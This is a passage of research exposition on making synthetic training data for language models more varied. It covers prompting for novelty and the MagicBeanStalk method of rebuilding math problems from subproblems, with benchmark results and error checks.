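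Changing the prompt is an easier option. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *IDEAFix* that telling a model to think outside the box made its ideas more novel than elaborate creativity methods did, but models from different companies still converged on similar ideas. Asking for novelty may therefore move all the outputs from the obvious answer to the same less obvious one, so an evaluator should measure diversity again after changing the prompt. Aerni and colleagues found that telling a model not to reproduce existing text reduced its overlap with text on the web but did not eliminate it.

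Similarity filters remove copies only after the model has written them, while more varied seeds address copying earlier. In the synthetic mathematics experiment, models trained on datasets with more seeds also performed better, but someone has to write or collect the seeds.

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can get more out of the seeds it already has. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on maths problems. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between right and wrong answers, so it learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. About 88% of a collection of 78,000 problems fell into one of these two groups.

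The simple way to make new problems is to show a stronger model a seed with its solution and ask for a variation. The researchers kept only the variations that gpt-oss-120b solved in some attempts but not others. Their own method takes more steps:

1. A stronger model breaks the seed into easier subproblems, and breaks those down further where necessary.
2. It writes new, harder versions of the simplest subproblems.
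3. It combines these into larger problems, following the structure of the original.
4. The researchers keep the results that gpt-oss-120b solves only some of the time.

They then trained the model on the seeds, the same number of direct variations, or the same number of rebuilt problems. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

| Training problems | Average score |
| --- | --- |
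| Original seeds | 65.3 |
| Direct variations of the seeds | 63.9 |
| Problems rebuilt from subproblems | 69.2 |

The direct variations did no better than the seeds. They scored 1.4 points lower, but that difference is too small to conclude that they were worse, especially with only one short training run per set. In a separate, longer experiment with eight tests, training on direct variations raised the model's score from 61.2 to 66.8. This was about as much as training on the best problems in the original collection (67.0), and less than training on rebuilt problems (69.8).

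A likely reason is that the variations changed too little. GPT-5.6 compared 300 problems from each method with their seeds and rated, from 1 to 5, how new each problem was and how well it preserved the reasoning the seed required. In mathematics, only 3.0% of the variations scored at least 4 on both, compared with 19.7% of the rebuilt problems. In finance, where the researchers also based the new problems on different documents, the figures were 17.0% and 86.0%. New source material may make it much easier to change the content while keeping the reasoning.

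The extra novelty requires many calls to strong models to break down, solve and check the parts of each rebuilt problem. Rebuilding may also introduce errors. When three other models checked 150 of the rebuilt maths problems, all three rejected the supplied answer for 8.0% of them, although these models could also be wrong about hard problems. Lu and colleagues point out that stricter filtering of the direct variations would not have the same effect, because a filter can remove a shallow variation but cannot turn it into a new problem.
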